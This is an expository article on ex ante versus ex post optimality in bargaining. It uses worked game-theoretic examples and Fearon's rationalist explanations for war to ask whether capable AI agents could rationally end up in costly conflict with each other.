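# Ex ante and ex post optimality in bargaining between AI agents: why conflict can be rational under uncertainty

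## What it means for a bargaining strategy to be optimal before and after the fact

In economics and game theory, a choice is optimal *ex ante* if it was the best one available given what the agent believed when it chose, and optimal *ex post* if it was the best one given what actually happened. A householder who buys fire insurance and never has a fire would have been richer without it, but buying it was still sensible at the time. The distinction matters in bargaining because agents must choose a strategy while unsure what the other side wants, what it can do and what it has already committed to.

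Bargaining arises when two or more agents could all gain from an agreement but want different agreements. Each has an outside option, which is what it gets if they don't agree. A house seller's outside option is to keep the house. Sometimes the outside option is conflict, meaning anything that uses up resources the parties could have divided, such as a war, a strike, sabotage, or a carried-out threat. The bargaining range is the set of agreements that every party prefers to conflict.

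Economists call an outcome Pareto-inefficient if another feasible outcome is better for at least one party and worse for none, and Pareto-efficient if there is no such alternative. An efficient outcome can be unfair, such as one in which one agent takes everything, because any change would leave that agent worse off. Conflict is Pareto-inefficient because it destroys part of what the parties could have shared, and there is a separate literature on why rational agents would ever fight.

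Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, applied the distinction to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), AI systems with broad, human-level or greater ability. He argued, in reply to the opposite view, that very capable systems will not necessarily avoid fighting each other just because conflict is bad for all of them ex post. They choose under uncertainty about each other, and agents with extreme enough preferences or priors (the probabilities an agent holds before it receives the relevant evidence) "might find the risk of conflict worth it ex ante". He attributed the uncertainty to private information, such as an agent's real chance of winning a fight, and to the need to commit to a demand without knowing the other side's commitment.

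DiGiovanni rejects only the inference from "conflict leaves everyone worse off" to "capable agents will not get into it". He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, and he does not expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because a wider range of counterparts will accept a fair demand.

### The 80/20 game

The claim can be checked in a small game where two agents divide 100 units. Each makes a binding demand, either high (80 units) or low (20), without seeing the other's. If the demands total 100 or less, each agent gets what it demanded plus half of any remainder. Two low demands therefore give each agent 50, while a high and a low demand give 80 and 20. Two high demands total 160, so the agents fight, which destroys 90 units and leaves each agent with 5.

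| | Other agent demands low | Other agent demands high |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent demands low** | 50, 50 | 20, 80 |
| **Agent demands high** | 80, 20 | 5, 5 |

In each cell the agent's own payoff comes first. Assume that every unit is worth the same to an agent as every other, so that units can stand in for utility, the number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. An agent that does not know the other's demand can then compare its options by expected utility: it multiplies the utility of each possible result by that result's probability and adds up. For an agent that puts probability 0.5 on the other demanding low, the sums are:

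- high demand: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 5 = 42.5
- low demand: 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 20 = 35

The high demand has the higher expected utility, by 7.5. The other agent has the same beliefs, so it also demands high. Both agents get 5, the lowest payoff in the game, even though each made the choice with the higher expected utility.

Looking back, each agent can see that a low demand would have earned it 20. It could not have acted on that knowledge, because the better demand depends on what the other agent demands, which it did not know. A high demand is better by 30 if the other agent demands low, but worse by 15 if the other demands high. No single demand is ex post optimal in both cases, so an agent cannot carry out the strategy "choose whatever turns out best". The same difficulty appears in more general settings. Brown University's lecture notes *Bayesian Games* (2025) define an ex post Nash equilibrium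 as a set of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' whatever private facts the players turn out to hold. The notes then construct a two-player game with no such equilibrium, because one player would have to act differently against two types of opponent and cannot tell which type it faces.

The 80/20 game is a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants to keep going if the other will swerve. DiGiovanni uses simultaneous Chicken to model two agents that each refuse to let the other's demand influence their own. The more each agent expects the other to swerve, the more reason it has to keep going.

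The weak point in the example is the assumption that each agent gives the other a 0.5 chance of yielding. Both were in fact going to demand high, so both beliefs were badly wrong. A pair of high demands is not a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others), since either agent would have switched had it known what the other would do. The example therefore shows that conflict can follow from correct reasoning on beliefs that are not absurd, but it doesn't show whether very capable agents would hold such beliefs about each other.

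### Individual optimality and joint efficiency

Whether an agent chose well is a separate question from whether the outcome was efficient, though discussions of rational conflict often conflate the two. In the 80/20 game, three of the four outcomes are efficient because they share out all 100 units. One of these is the equal split of (50, 50), but either agent could have got 80 by demanding high while the other demanded low. At (80, 20), neither agent could have gained by changing only its own demand, because the one with 20 would have dropped to 5 and the one with 80 would have dropped to 50.

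Pareto efficiency also does not determine which efficient outcome the agents should aim for, and that is what they disagree about. DiGiovanni emphasizes this point and distinguishes bargaining problems from what he calls collective action problems, in which the agents agree on an outcome they would all like to reach and need only a means of reaching it. The usual example of a collective action problem is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal, but each does better by betraying the other no matter what the other does. The players can solve this problem if each promises to cooperate if and only if the other does, and both can verify the promises. In a bargaining problem, the agents may insist on different efficient outcomes, and there is no obvious guarantee that greater capability resolves the disagreement.

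Strategies that are individually optimal ex ante can also be jointly inefficient ex ante, even by the agents' own beliefs. At probability 0.5, each agent does best by demanding high. But suppose that before they choose, someone offers them a binding contract to split the units equally. Each would sign, because a certain 50 is better than a gamble worth 42.5.

Without the contract, both agents still demand high, because each controls only its own demand. Demanding low does not make the other side demand low as well, so an agent that puts the probability of a low demand from the other side at 0.5 values its own low demand at 35. It could count on 50 only if something tied the two demands together. At that probability, risking conflict is therefore better than demanding low alone but worse than the contract. An agent that put the probability at 0.7 would value its own high demand at 57.5 and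 turn the contract down.

### The interim stage

In the basic 80/20 game, neither agent has private information about itself. Real bargainers usually do, which calls for a stage between ex ante and ex post. Game theorists call an agent's private information its type. A Brown University source describes three stages, which differ in who knows which type. Ex ante, no agent knows even its own type, and each values a strategy by averaging its own utility over every combination of types. At the interim stage, an agent knows its own type and averages over the other agent's possible types, using probabilities that take its own type into account. Ex post, it knows both types and no longer needs to average over them.

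An agent's judgment of the same contract can change as it learns more. In a variation on the game, each agent has a one-in-five chance of holding a hidden advantage that would give it 30 units from a clash instead of 5, and still assigns a probability of 0.5 to the other demanding high. Before an agent knows whether it has the advantage, a high demand has an expected value of 0.8 × 42.5 + 0.2 × 55 = 45, so it would sign the equal-split contract. At the middle stage, if it learns that it has the advantage, the expected value of a high demand rises to 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 30 = 55, and it refuses to sign. If the other agent then also demands high, the advantaged agent gets 30 and would have done better with the contract.

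DiGiovanni notes that what he calls "ex ante" is often, strictly speaking, "interim" in Bayesian game theory, because an agent choosing a bargaining strategy already knows its own private information. The difference matters little for a single agent's choice, because a strategy is a complete plan with an action for every type the agent might turn out to be. If the plan is best on average, it must also be best for each type that has some chance of occurring, since otherwise the agent could raise the average by changing its action for that type. Notes from Brown University include a proof that ex ante and interim equilibria coincide. The proof assumes a common prior, meaning that the agents' beliefs differ only because they have received different information, which the notes describe as a strong assumption. DiGiovanni allows agents to start from different priors, in which case "ex ante" refers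 to each agent's own probabilities.

The stage at which optimality is judged matters a great deal for arrangements between agents, though not for a single agent's strategy. An agent that knows it has the advantage does not benefit from the fact that a contract would have suited it had it been weaker.

### Six concepts of efficiency

A decision rule fixes an outcome for every combination of the agents' types. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, Holmstrom and Myerson (1983) compared six concepts of efficiency for such rules, which differ in the stage at which the agents judge a rule and in whether incentive constraints count. Myerson (2007) later explained these constraints in his Nobel lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*. People will not reveal private information honestly, or follow instructions that others cannot monitor, unless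 they have an incentive to. A rule is incentive-compatible if honesty and obedience are each agent's best policy when it expects the others to be honest and obedient too.

| When agents judge the rule | Classical efficiency: every feasible rule is an alternative | Incentive efficiency: only incentive-compatible rules are alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| **Ex ante** (own type unknown) | No alternative raises one agent's expected utility without lowering another's | The same test over the smaller set |
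| **Interim** (own type known) | No alternative is better for some type of some agent and worse for no type of any agent | The same test over the smaller set |
| **Ex post** (all types known) | No alternative is better for some agent in some state and worse for no agent in any state | Holmstrom and Myerson set this concept aside |

Čopič (2017), in *Robust Efficient Decision Rules*, explains the empty corner by noting that Holmstrom and Myerson took all information to be public at the ex post stage, so that no incentive problem remains and the classical test is the right one. Čopič disagrees. He argues that a rule agents would not honestly follow was never a real alternative, and that it does not become one when the facts come out. This matters for conflict because the settlement that both sides can identify after a war may be one they had no means of reaching beforehand. Hahn and Yannelis,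 in *Efficiency and incentive compatibility in differential information economies*, add to the six concepts others that depend on whether agents pool their private information.

*Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) states that, in the classical sense, ex ante efficiency implies ex post efficiency in every state, which limits what the 2023 claim can mean. If a plan leads to conflict with positive probability in some state, replacing the conflict in that state alone with a settlement both agents prefer raises both agents' expected utilities. A plan that risks conflict is therefore never classically efficient ex ante. Conflict could be worth risking in advance only from an individual agent's standpoint, or when the comparison is limited to rules that satisfy incentive constraints.

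An agreement can be efficient ex post without being efficient ex ante. Suppose there are two equally likely states. In one, a unit is worth 2 to the first agent and 1 to the second, and in the other these values are reversed. Splitting 100 units equally in both states is efficient ex post, because neither agent can have more without the other having less. But the equal split gives each agent an expected utility of 75, while giving all 100 units to whichever agent values them more would give each an expected utility of 100.

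When a bargaining rule must satisfy incentive constraints, it can be efficient ex ante and still waste resources ex post. Myerson demonstrates this with an object worth $0 or $80 to its seller and $100 or $20 to a buyer. Each trader knows only its own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. Myerson calls a seller at $0 or a buyer at $100 weak, because they would accept a wider range of prices, and a seller at $80 or a buyer at $20 strong. Both can gain from trade unless both are strong.

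If a mediator asked both traders for their values and set the price halfway between, a weak seller would lie. An honest weak seller gets a price of $10 or $50 with equal probability, for an expected profit of $30. Claiming to be strong gives it a half chance of selling at $90, for an expected profit of $45. To prevent this, the mediator has to make claiming strength less profitable. In the best symmetric plan that does so, when exactly one trader reports being strong, the trade goes through with probability 5/6, at a price that leaves the strong trader no profit. A weak trader then expects $33.33 whether it lies or tells the truth. Under this plan, a mutually beneficial sale falls through with probability 1/12 (a half chance that exactly one trader is strong, times 1/6). No incentive-compatible plan has a lower failure rate, and none gives both traders a higher ex ante expected profit than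 the $16.67 they get here. Each lost sale is inefficient ex post, but the plan is still the best the traders could have agreed on before they knew their own values.

A strong trader that already knows its type will dislike this plan because it never profits from it. It would do better under another of Myerson's plans, in which a strong and a weak trader trade only half the time, but at a price that favors the strong trader. That plan gives a strong trader an expected profit of 5, but it loses a beneficial sale with probability 1/4, three times as often as under the first plan. It is interim incentive efficient because no incentive-compatible alternative is better for every type. So an agent that learns it is strong before the parties agree on a procedure may hold out for one under which talks break down more often. In *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules*, Crawford (1985) studied how the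 limits that private information places on contracts depend on when agents commit to a mechanism. Holmstrom and Myerson found that agents may unanimously reject an incentive-efficient rule. They called rules that withstand such rejection durable and proved that efficient durable rules exist.

The agents in the basic 80/20 game clash because they have no mediator or anything else to link their demands before they bind themselves. Incentive constraints of this kind don't explain the clash, since neither agent has private information. A trusted mediator could prevent it by tossing a coin to decide which agent to tell to demand high and which to demand low. If the other obeys, the agent told to demand high gets 80 by obeying and 50 by disobeying, and the agent told to demand low gets 20 by obeying and 5 by disobeying. Both therefore obey, they never fight, and each has an expected payoff of 50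 before the toss. Myerson's traders have a mediator but still lose some good trades, because neither can prove what the object is worth to it.

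## Why costly conflict is a puzzle for rational agents

In the 80/20 game, the agents must commit themselves before they can talk. Most opponents can talk first, and both know that a fight would harm them, so it is hard to see why they would not settle beforehand on terms they both prefer. Political scientists have studied this puzzle mainly for wars between states, and *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gave it an influential formulation. Fearon asked whether two states could still end up fighting if each acted as a single rational agent. He set aside leaders who misjudge wars out of bias and leaders who leave soldiers and citizens to suffer the losses, though he thought the second problem very important in practice.

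### The bargaining range

Suppose that A and B disagree over how to divide something, such as territory. Call the whole of it 1 and A's share x, so that B gets 1 − x. In its simplest form, Fearon's argument has three premises:

- If the sides fight, A wins with probability p and B wins with probability 1 − p. The winner takes everything.
- Fighting costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, whoever wins. Both amounts are above zero, and they are relative to the value of the prize, so a side that cares little about winning has a high cost even if it expects little damage.
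- Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that a gamble is worth its average result to them.

A fight is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. A prefers a settlement to fighting if its share x is above p − c_A, and B, which receives 1 − x, prefers one if x is below p + c_B. Because both costs are positive, p − c_A is always lower than p + c_B, so both sides prefer any division between those limits to fighting. The width of this bargaining range is c_A + c_B, the total amount the sides save by not fighting.

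Fearon illustrates this with two players who can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. They can also fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. The fight is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 20 = $30 to each player. Any split that gives each player more than $30 therefore leaves both better off than fighting.

Greed alone does not change this result. If A could make a single final offer and knew B's costs, it would claim just under $70, and B would accept the remainder because it expects only $30 from a fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that in a simple bargaining model where both sides know all the relevant facts, a side always prefers buying off a dissatisfied opponent to fighting it, however large the concession. Suppose that A had a 0.9 chance of winning the $100. It would expect $70 from a fight, so it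 would want at least that much to settle. Paying A $70 would leave B with $30, whereas B would lose $10 on average by fighting.

### Wanted and unwanted wars

Many scholars distinguish unwanted wars, which leaders would have preferred to avoid, from wanted wars, which leaders saw as a costly but worthwhile gamble. On the conventional view, wanted wars are easy to explain because they happen only when no settlement exists that both sides would prefer to fighting, which makes them Pareto-efficient.

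Fearon objects that this view confuses ex ante with ex post efficiency. Any war that costs both sides something is inefficient ex post, since both would have been better off reaching the same final division without fighting, even if both entered the war willingly and the winner does not regret it. (The exception is a war between sides that enjoy fighting for its own sake.) Both sides also know ex ante that fighting will be costly, so they can bargain over the losses that a settlement would avoid. If a leader wanted a war, we can infer that the leader preferred fighting to the terms then on offer, but not that no better terms were possible.

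The same reasoning undermines a common explanation of war, formalized by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, that war can be rational if both sides expect more from fighting than from remaining at peace. Suppose that A holds $20 of the $100 and B holds $80. A fight is worth $30 to A, so A would gain by starting one. But if B handed over $15, A would have $35 and B would have $65, and both would be better off than if they fought. A's expected gain explains why A is dissatisfied with what it has, but to explain a war, one must also say why B did not make that offer or why A did not accept it.

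A fight is worth only $60 to the two sides together. If they already hold the full $100 between them and agree on the odds, at most one of them can expect to gain by fighting.

Fearon similarly criticizes explanations that appeal to anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could stop them from using force. Anarchy explains why states are able to fight, but not why they would choose to when less destructive ways of settling the dispute exist, unless one adds that nobody can enforce those alternatives.

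### Three assumptions behind the bargaining range

Fearon identifies three substantive assumptions behind the result and considers none of them especially strong. The first is that there is a true probability that A would win. The two sides may estimate it differently, and if both are optimistic enough, they may find no split that both would accept. Fearon replies that rational sides know there can be only one true probability, and therefore know that some settlement is better for both than fighting. But a side can know that a bargaining range exists without knowing whether a given offer falls inside it. The assumption can hold even if chance plays no part in the fight. If A were certain to win, p would be 1, and both sides would still prefer any split that gave A more than $80.

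The second assumption is that neither side is risk-seeking, meaning that neither prefers an even chance of getting everything or nothing to getting half for certain. Sides that dislike risk have a wider range of settlements they both prefer to fighting than risk-neutral sides do. If both dislike risk, such settlements exist even when fighting uses up no resources.

The third assumption is that the sides can divide the prize as finely as they like. Some prizes seem indivisible. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and it probably occurred to no one that the candidates might take turns. Fearon accepts that indivisibility could in principle explain a war, but he doubts that it often does, because one side can usually compensate the other with money or with concessions on another issue. The United States bought Louisiana from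 France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Fearon suspects that when leaders cannot make such trades, the obstacle is usually domestic politics rather than the nature of the prize.

### The costless lottery

Powell argues that even a completely indivisible prize leaves room for a deal. A war over such a prize is a lottery that destroys part of the prize's value. If A wins with probability p and fighting destroys a fraction d of the value, the war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. Drawing lots with the same odds would be worth p to A and 1 − p to B, which is more for both. Fearon had already mentioned random allocation as a way to create intermediate settlements, giving the example of Mafia bosses who used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

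If the players were instead contesting an object worth $100 that they could not split or sell, they could toss a coin for it. The toss would be worth $50 to each, compared with $30 for a fight. Powell notes that this also works for risk-seeking agents, because a coin toss keeps the gamble and removes only the cost of fighting.

After the toss, the loser has nothing, but a fight would still be worth $30 to it. Unless something binds it to the result, it will fight, and the winner's $100 will shrink to an expected $30. Both players can foresee this, so an unenforced toss is worth no more to them than fighting. Powell compares the toss to arbitration, which saves the parties the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. The war in his basic model does not have this problem because it eliminates the loser.

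Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a problem of commitment. This seems right for agents that agree on the odds of winning a conflict. A lottery for the indivisible good would help less if the agents disagreed about who would win the conflict, since they would also disagree about what odds the lottery should use.

### A taxonomy of causes

Fearon's own solution to the puzzle consists of two mechanisms. One is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it, and the other is an inability to commit to a deal. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, extended this account to AGIs. They define costly conflict as an outcome that is inefficient ex post and rational agents as ones that maximize expected utility. In the part of the series titled *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, they list three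 main causes:

- **Private information.** An agent does not know how strong the other is or how willing it is to fight, and the other cannot or will not disclose it. The agent may then take a calculated risk that the other will give way.
- **Inability to commit to peace.** There is a settlement that all the agents prefer to conflict, but at least one of them would have a reason to break it.
- **Miscoordination.** The agents choose strategies that clash, for example because each commits to a demand without knowing what the other has committed to.

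Clifton and colleagues add miscoordination, which occurs in the basic 80/20 game, to Fearon's list. Fearon assumes that agents will reach an efficient equilibrium if one exists, while Clifton and colleagues assume only that agents maximize expected utility, which does not guarantee that they reach any equilibrium. Fearon did consider a coordination problem in which each state would attack only if it expected the other to attack, but he thought it farfetched that two states able to communicate would fail to solve it. Both states in that problem want the same peaceful outcome, whereas each agent in the 80/20 game wants the other to give way, so talking may not be enough to prevent miscoordination.

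Clifton and colleagues believe that the three main causes cover all costly conflict between rational agents, except for a few implausible edge cases. In an appendix, they add those cases and argue informally that the full list is exhaustive. They start with games that have no efficient equilibrium. Kalai and colleagues proved in 2010 that agents without private information can reach, in equilibrium, any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself alone, provided they can make conditional commitments and randomize jointly. So if such agents have no efficient equilibrium, they must lack at least one of those abilities. If the agents do have private information, that may be the cause instead.

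When a game does have an efficient equilibrium, agents that fail to reach it must either be playing an inefficient equilibrium or not be in equilibrium at all. Agents usually end up out of equilibrium because they miscoordinate. Clifton and colleagues also allow for an agent that refuses to cooperate because it fears opponents who punish cooperators, but they consider this implausible.

The overall structure of the argument is sound, since a game either has an efficient equilibrium or does not, and agents either play it or do not. The details are less secure. Clifton and colleagues leave inefficient equilibria out of their three main causes because they think agents are unlikely to coordinate on one. Yet Slantchev, in *The Power to Hurt* (2003), modeled states that may fight with complete information, even though peace could also be an equilibrium and fighting only harms them. Powell considers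 such results a weak answer to the puzzle unless a convincing theory explains why agents would end up in the worse equilibrium.

The treatment of indivisibility is also inconsistent. The full taxonomy lists indivisibility without the ability to randomize as a cause of inefficient conflict, but according to a footnote, a fight over an indivisible prize is not inefficient for rational agents. The correct answer depends on whether a lottery counts as a feasible alternative. If the agents could draw lots but could not hold the loser to the result, they have a commitment problem. Fighting may have been their best option if they had no way to draw lots.

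A more serious gap is that agents can share all their information but start from different priors. If each is certain that it would win the $100, each expects a fight to be worth $80, and no split gives both that much. They will fight, and one of them will turn out to be wrong. Neither agent is hiding anything, an enforceable treaty would not help, and each may have predicted the other's behavior correctly. The informal argument therefore seems to require a common prior, which DiGiovanni's 2023 claim about AGIs does not assume.

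### Inability to commit to peace

The standard example of a commitment problem is preventive war, in which a declining side attacks while it still has the advantage. Suppose A and B have $100 to divide every year, and each values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, so the whole stream of payments is worth $1,000. A war would cost each side a one-time $100 and give the winner the entire stream. A has a 0.3 chance of winning this year, but both sides know that this will rise to 0.7 next year and stay there.

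A war now is worth 0.3 × 1,000 − 100 = $200 to A and 0.7 × 1,000 − 100 = $600 to B. Both would prefer a permanent split of $30 a year for A and $70 a year for B, which is worth $300 and $700. But A would not keep to it. From next year, a war would be worth $600 to A, so A would demand at least that much of a stream worth $1,000. This leaves at most $400 for B, or $360 at today's value. Even if A also gave up all of this year's $100, B could count on no more than $460 from peace. B expects $600 from attacking now, so it attacks.

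Powell's general condition is that war follows when one side's power, meaning what it could secure for itself by fighting, grows in a single period by more than the surplus that peace would save. Here A's power grows from $200 to $600, which is worth $540 today, so the increase is $340. That exceeds the surplus, which is the $200 that war would destroy. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.4, A could credibly leave B with as much as $730, and war would be avoidable.

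What B gets later depends on who sets the terms. In Fearon's version of the model, the rising side (A) makes a take-it-or-leave-it demand every year, and the declining side (B) attacks whenever δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)². Here p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, and δ is the value today of a dollar next year. B's cost is one year's worth of the prize, so c_B is 1. With δ = 0.9 and a rise from 0.3 to 0.4, the left side of the inequality is 0.06 and the right side is 0.01. B still attacks, because it knows A would use its stronger position to claim the entire surplus.

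The two sides in this example agree on the odds, the costs and what each wants, so neither is uncertain about the other. The conflict would happen even if nothing were uncertain. If B were sure to win this year and A were sure to win from next year on, B would have even more reason to attack. More information would therefore not prevent a preventive war, though a way to enforce the permanent split would. Fearon stresses that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, and need not fear a future attack. He adds that the rising side can have an incentive to give away or limit the sources of its new strength to avoid provoking an attack.

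A commitment problem can also arise when striking first gives a large advantage. In the example with the single $100 prize, if whichever player attacks first wins with probability 0.75, a surprise attack is worth 75 − 20 = $55. Each player then needs at least $55 to refrain from attacking, and a $100 prize is too small to give both that much. An even split would be better for both than a simultaneous fight, but neither could trust the other to respect it. Fearon doubts that this problem alone has caused many wars. European leaders in 1914 thought that striking first was a great advantage, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He thinks first-strike advantages mainly make other causes of war more dangerous by narrowing the range of settlements that the sides can enforce.

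Powell also describes a case that does not depend on a shift in power. Peace can be expensive if each side must keep arming to deter the other. If permanent deterrence costs more than a war is expected to, at least one side may prefer to fight now rather than keep arming. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war.

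The length of some wars suggests that such problems matter in practice. Powell, citing later work by Fearon, reports that 70 of the 123 civil wars that started between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, both sides usually have a good idea of each other's strength and resolve, so private information is a poor explanation for why they continue. Powell also argues that Britain went to war in 1939 because it had become more certain about Hitler's aims and was unwilling to satisfy them. This example is less clear-cut because, as Powell acknowledges, the evidence from before the summer of 1940 also fits an account in which Hitler gambled that Britain would back down.

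Commitment problems and uncertainty can also work together. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power, and no one could have enforced a Russian promise of restraint in the Balkans. But German leaders also seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon therefore thinks it hard to argue that the motive to fight before Russia grew stronger produced the war alone. He thinks it more likely made German leaders much more willing to risk war with Russia.

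## Private information and the calculated risk of conflict

The other mechanism in Fearon's account is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. The German leaders who hoped in 1914 that Russia would give way, for example, did not know how willing it was to fight. Historians have often explained wars by this kind of ignorance. On their accounts, North Korea misjudged American willingness to defend South Korea, and the United States then misjudged China's willingness to defend North Korea. Fearon thinks such explanations are incomplete because they do not explain why a rational side would risk war when it knows it might be wrong, or why it did not simply ask the other side.

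### The best demand under uncertainty

Suppose again that A and B are dividing a prize worth 1, that A would win a fight with probability p, and that fighting costs them c_A and c_B. A makes a final demand for a share x, and B either accepts the remaining 1 − x or fights. Both sides agree on p. B knows c_B, but A knows only how likely each possible value of c_B is.

A party can also make a demand by taking what it wants instead of asking for it. *Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024), a survey of formal models, gives the example of Joseph of Austria, who sent troops into Bavaria in 1778. He believed that Frederick of Prussia would not fight over it, but Frederick did.

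B fights if a war is worth more to it than the share it would be left with, which is the case when c_B is below x − p. A larger demand therefore brings A more if B accepts, but B is more likely to refuse it. If H(x − p) is the probability that B's cost is below x − p, A's expected payoff is

H(x − p) × (p − c_A) + [1 − H(x − p)] × x

Now let A raise its demand by a tiny amount ε. With probability 1 − H(x − p), B accepts anyway and A gains ε. But the increase also turns some acceptances into wars. The probability of this is h(x − p) × ε, where h is the density of B's cost (how much probability lies around that value), and each such war costs A the difference between x and p − c_A. A should keep raising its demand until the gain and the loss balance:

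1 − H(x − p) = h(x − p) × (x − p + c_A)

The core of Fearon's Claim 2 is that A's best demand always carries some risk of war if A's own cost is low enough. His proof assumes that B's cost could be arbitrarily close to zero and that the ratio h/(1 − H) never falls as the cost rises. The second assumption guarantees a single best demand and holds for many common distributions.

### A worked case

Suppose p is 0.5, A's cost is 0.1, and B's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.4. A fight is then worth 0.4 to A. B never refuses a demand of 0.5 and always refuses one above 0.9. For a demand x between these values, the chance of war is (x − 0.5)/0.4, and the balancing condition reduces to 0.4 − (x − 0.5) = (x − 0.5) + 0.1, so A's best demand is 0.65.

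| A's demand | Chance of war | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.550 |
| **0.65** | **37.5%** | **0.556** |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.550 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.400 |

The risky demand gives A 0.15 more than the safe demand of 0.5 if B accepts and 0.1 less if B refuses. B is likely enough to accept that the risk is worth taking.

B refuses only when its cost is below 0.15. In expectation, each of these wars gives A 0.4 and B at most 0.5, so both would have done better with a split of 0.45 for A and 0.55 for B, whatever B's cost. A could have proposed that split without knowing more about B, but did not because B would usually settle for much less. The gamble raises A's expected payoff by 0.056 and lowers B's by 0.122, so the risk of war reduces their combined expected payoff by 0.066.

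The clash in the basic 80/20 game required both agents to hold badly mistaken beliefs. In the game with private information, A's probabilities are correct and each side's strategy is a best reply to the other's, yet three disputes in eight end in war. If B refuses A's demand, A will regret making it, but B will not regret refusing, because fighting was better for it than accepting.

The risk depends heavily on A's own cost. With the other numbers unchanged, the chance of war is (0.4 − c_A)/0.8, so it falls to 25% if A's cost is 0.2 and to zero once A's cost reaches 0.4. At a cost of 0.4, A makes the safe demand of 0.5, because raising it by a small ε gains ε but adds a 2.5ε chance of losing 0.4, and the expected gain and loss cancel out.

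War can become more likely when B's potential costs are higher. If B's cost could be anything up to 0.8, A would demand 0.85 and the chance of war would rise to about 44%, because A would be less certain about what B would accept. Better information would make war less likely. Suppose a test told A whether B's cost was in the lower or upper half of the original range. If it was in the lower half, A would demand 0.55 and B would refuse a quarter of the time. If it was in the upper half, A would demand 0.7 and B would always accept. The overall chance of war would fall from 37.5% to 12.5%.

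If A is stronger, it demands more, but the chance of war stays the same as long as its best demand is less than the whole prize. Fearon uses this result to rebut the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who argued that states are very unlikely to fight if they agree on their relative strength.

Baliga and Sjöström also analyze a version in which B's cost can take only two values. Suppose these are 0.05 and 0.35 and the other numbers are as before. A can demand 0.55, which B accepts in either case, or 0.85, which B accepts only if its cost is high. The larger demand is better for A whenever the probability of a high cost is above one third. If the probability is just above that threshold, A can rationally make a demand that it expects to lead to war almost two times out of three. In this procedure, the threat of war separates the two kinds of opponent, because if A never risked a fight, a B with a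 high cost could always get the terms that a B with a low cost requires.

### Why talk does not help

If A knew B's cost exactly, it would demand 0.5 + c_B, and B would have no reason to fight. B could seemingly prevent a war just by telling A its cost. Fearon tested this idea by letting B announce anything it liked, at no cost to either side, before A chose its demand.

Suppose that A demanded 0.5 if B said "we will fight" and 0.65 otherwise. If B's cost were 0.3, it would accept a demand of 0.65 and keep 0.35, but it could keep 0.5 by claiming that it would fight. Every type of B that would accept the larger demand has the same incentive, so all of them would make that claim. A would then learn nothing from it and would go back to demanding 0.65.

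Fearon's proof generalizes this. A never makes a demand that B is certain to refuse, since it could get p for sure by demanding p. So if two announcements led to different demands, some kinds of B would accept the larger demand, and they would do better by making the other announcement. A must therefore make the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing. The proof covers only equilibria in which A does not choose its demand at random. Fearon conjectured that the result holds more generally and found no counterexample, but could not prove it.

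Talk is useless in this game because every kind of B wants A to demand less. Baliga and Sjöström describe a different situation, in which striking first is an advantage and most players would attack only out of fear of being attacked. A player that wants peace then has a reason to learn what the other intends, so that it can choose the same action. Messages that don't directly affect payoffs can keep the peace between the players most averse to war if committed aggressors are rare enough. Fearon notes that a side may have reason to be truthful if it will face similar disputes often enough for its reputation to matter.

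Exaggerating resolve is only one form of misrepresentation. A state may hide its military strength because revealing it would help the other side prepare or spoil a surprise attack. It may also hide how willing it is to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

### Costly signals

An announcement is informative only if B does something it would not do if it were less resolute. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, and making public threats that would hurt leaders politically at home if they failed to carry them out.

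Not every expense signals resolve. Suppose B can pay a fee to have A demand 0.5 of the prize instead of 0.65. If B's cost of fighting is 0.3, it would accept either demand, so it would pay up to 0.15 for the smaller one. If its cost is 0.05, it would fight over the larger demand and end up with 0.45, so it would pay only up to 0.05 for the smaller one. A fee that takes the same share of the prize from both types of B would therefore deter the resolute type first.

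The signal must therefore be less costly for a B that is more willing to fight, as is true of an action that might start a war. Suppose mobilizing makes A reduce its demand to 0.5 but has a probability r of setting off a war by itself. If war costs B 0.3, B expects 0.5 − 0.3r from mobilizing and 0.35 otherwise, so it mobilizes only if r is below 0.5. If war costs B only 0.05, it would mobilize at almost any risk. Mobilizing therefore distinguishes between the two only if it carries at least a 50% chance of war. This example takes A's responses as given, while a complete model would derive them, but it illustrates Fearon's point that a state may rationally risk war to show that it would fight. He concludes that costly signals generally do not eliminate the danger of war by miscalculation and can even increase it.

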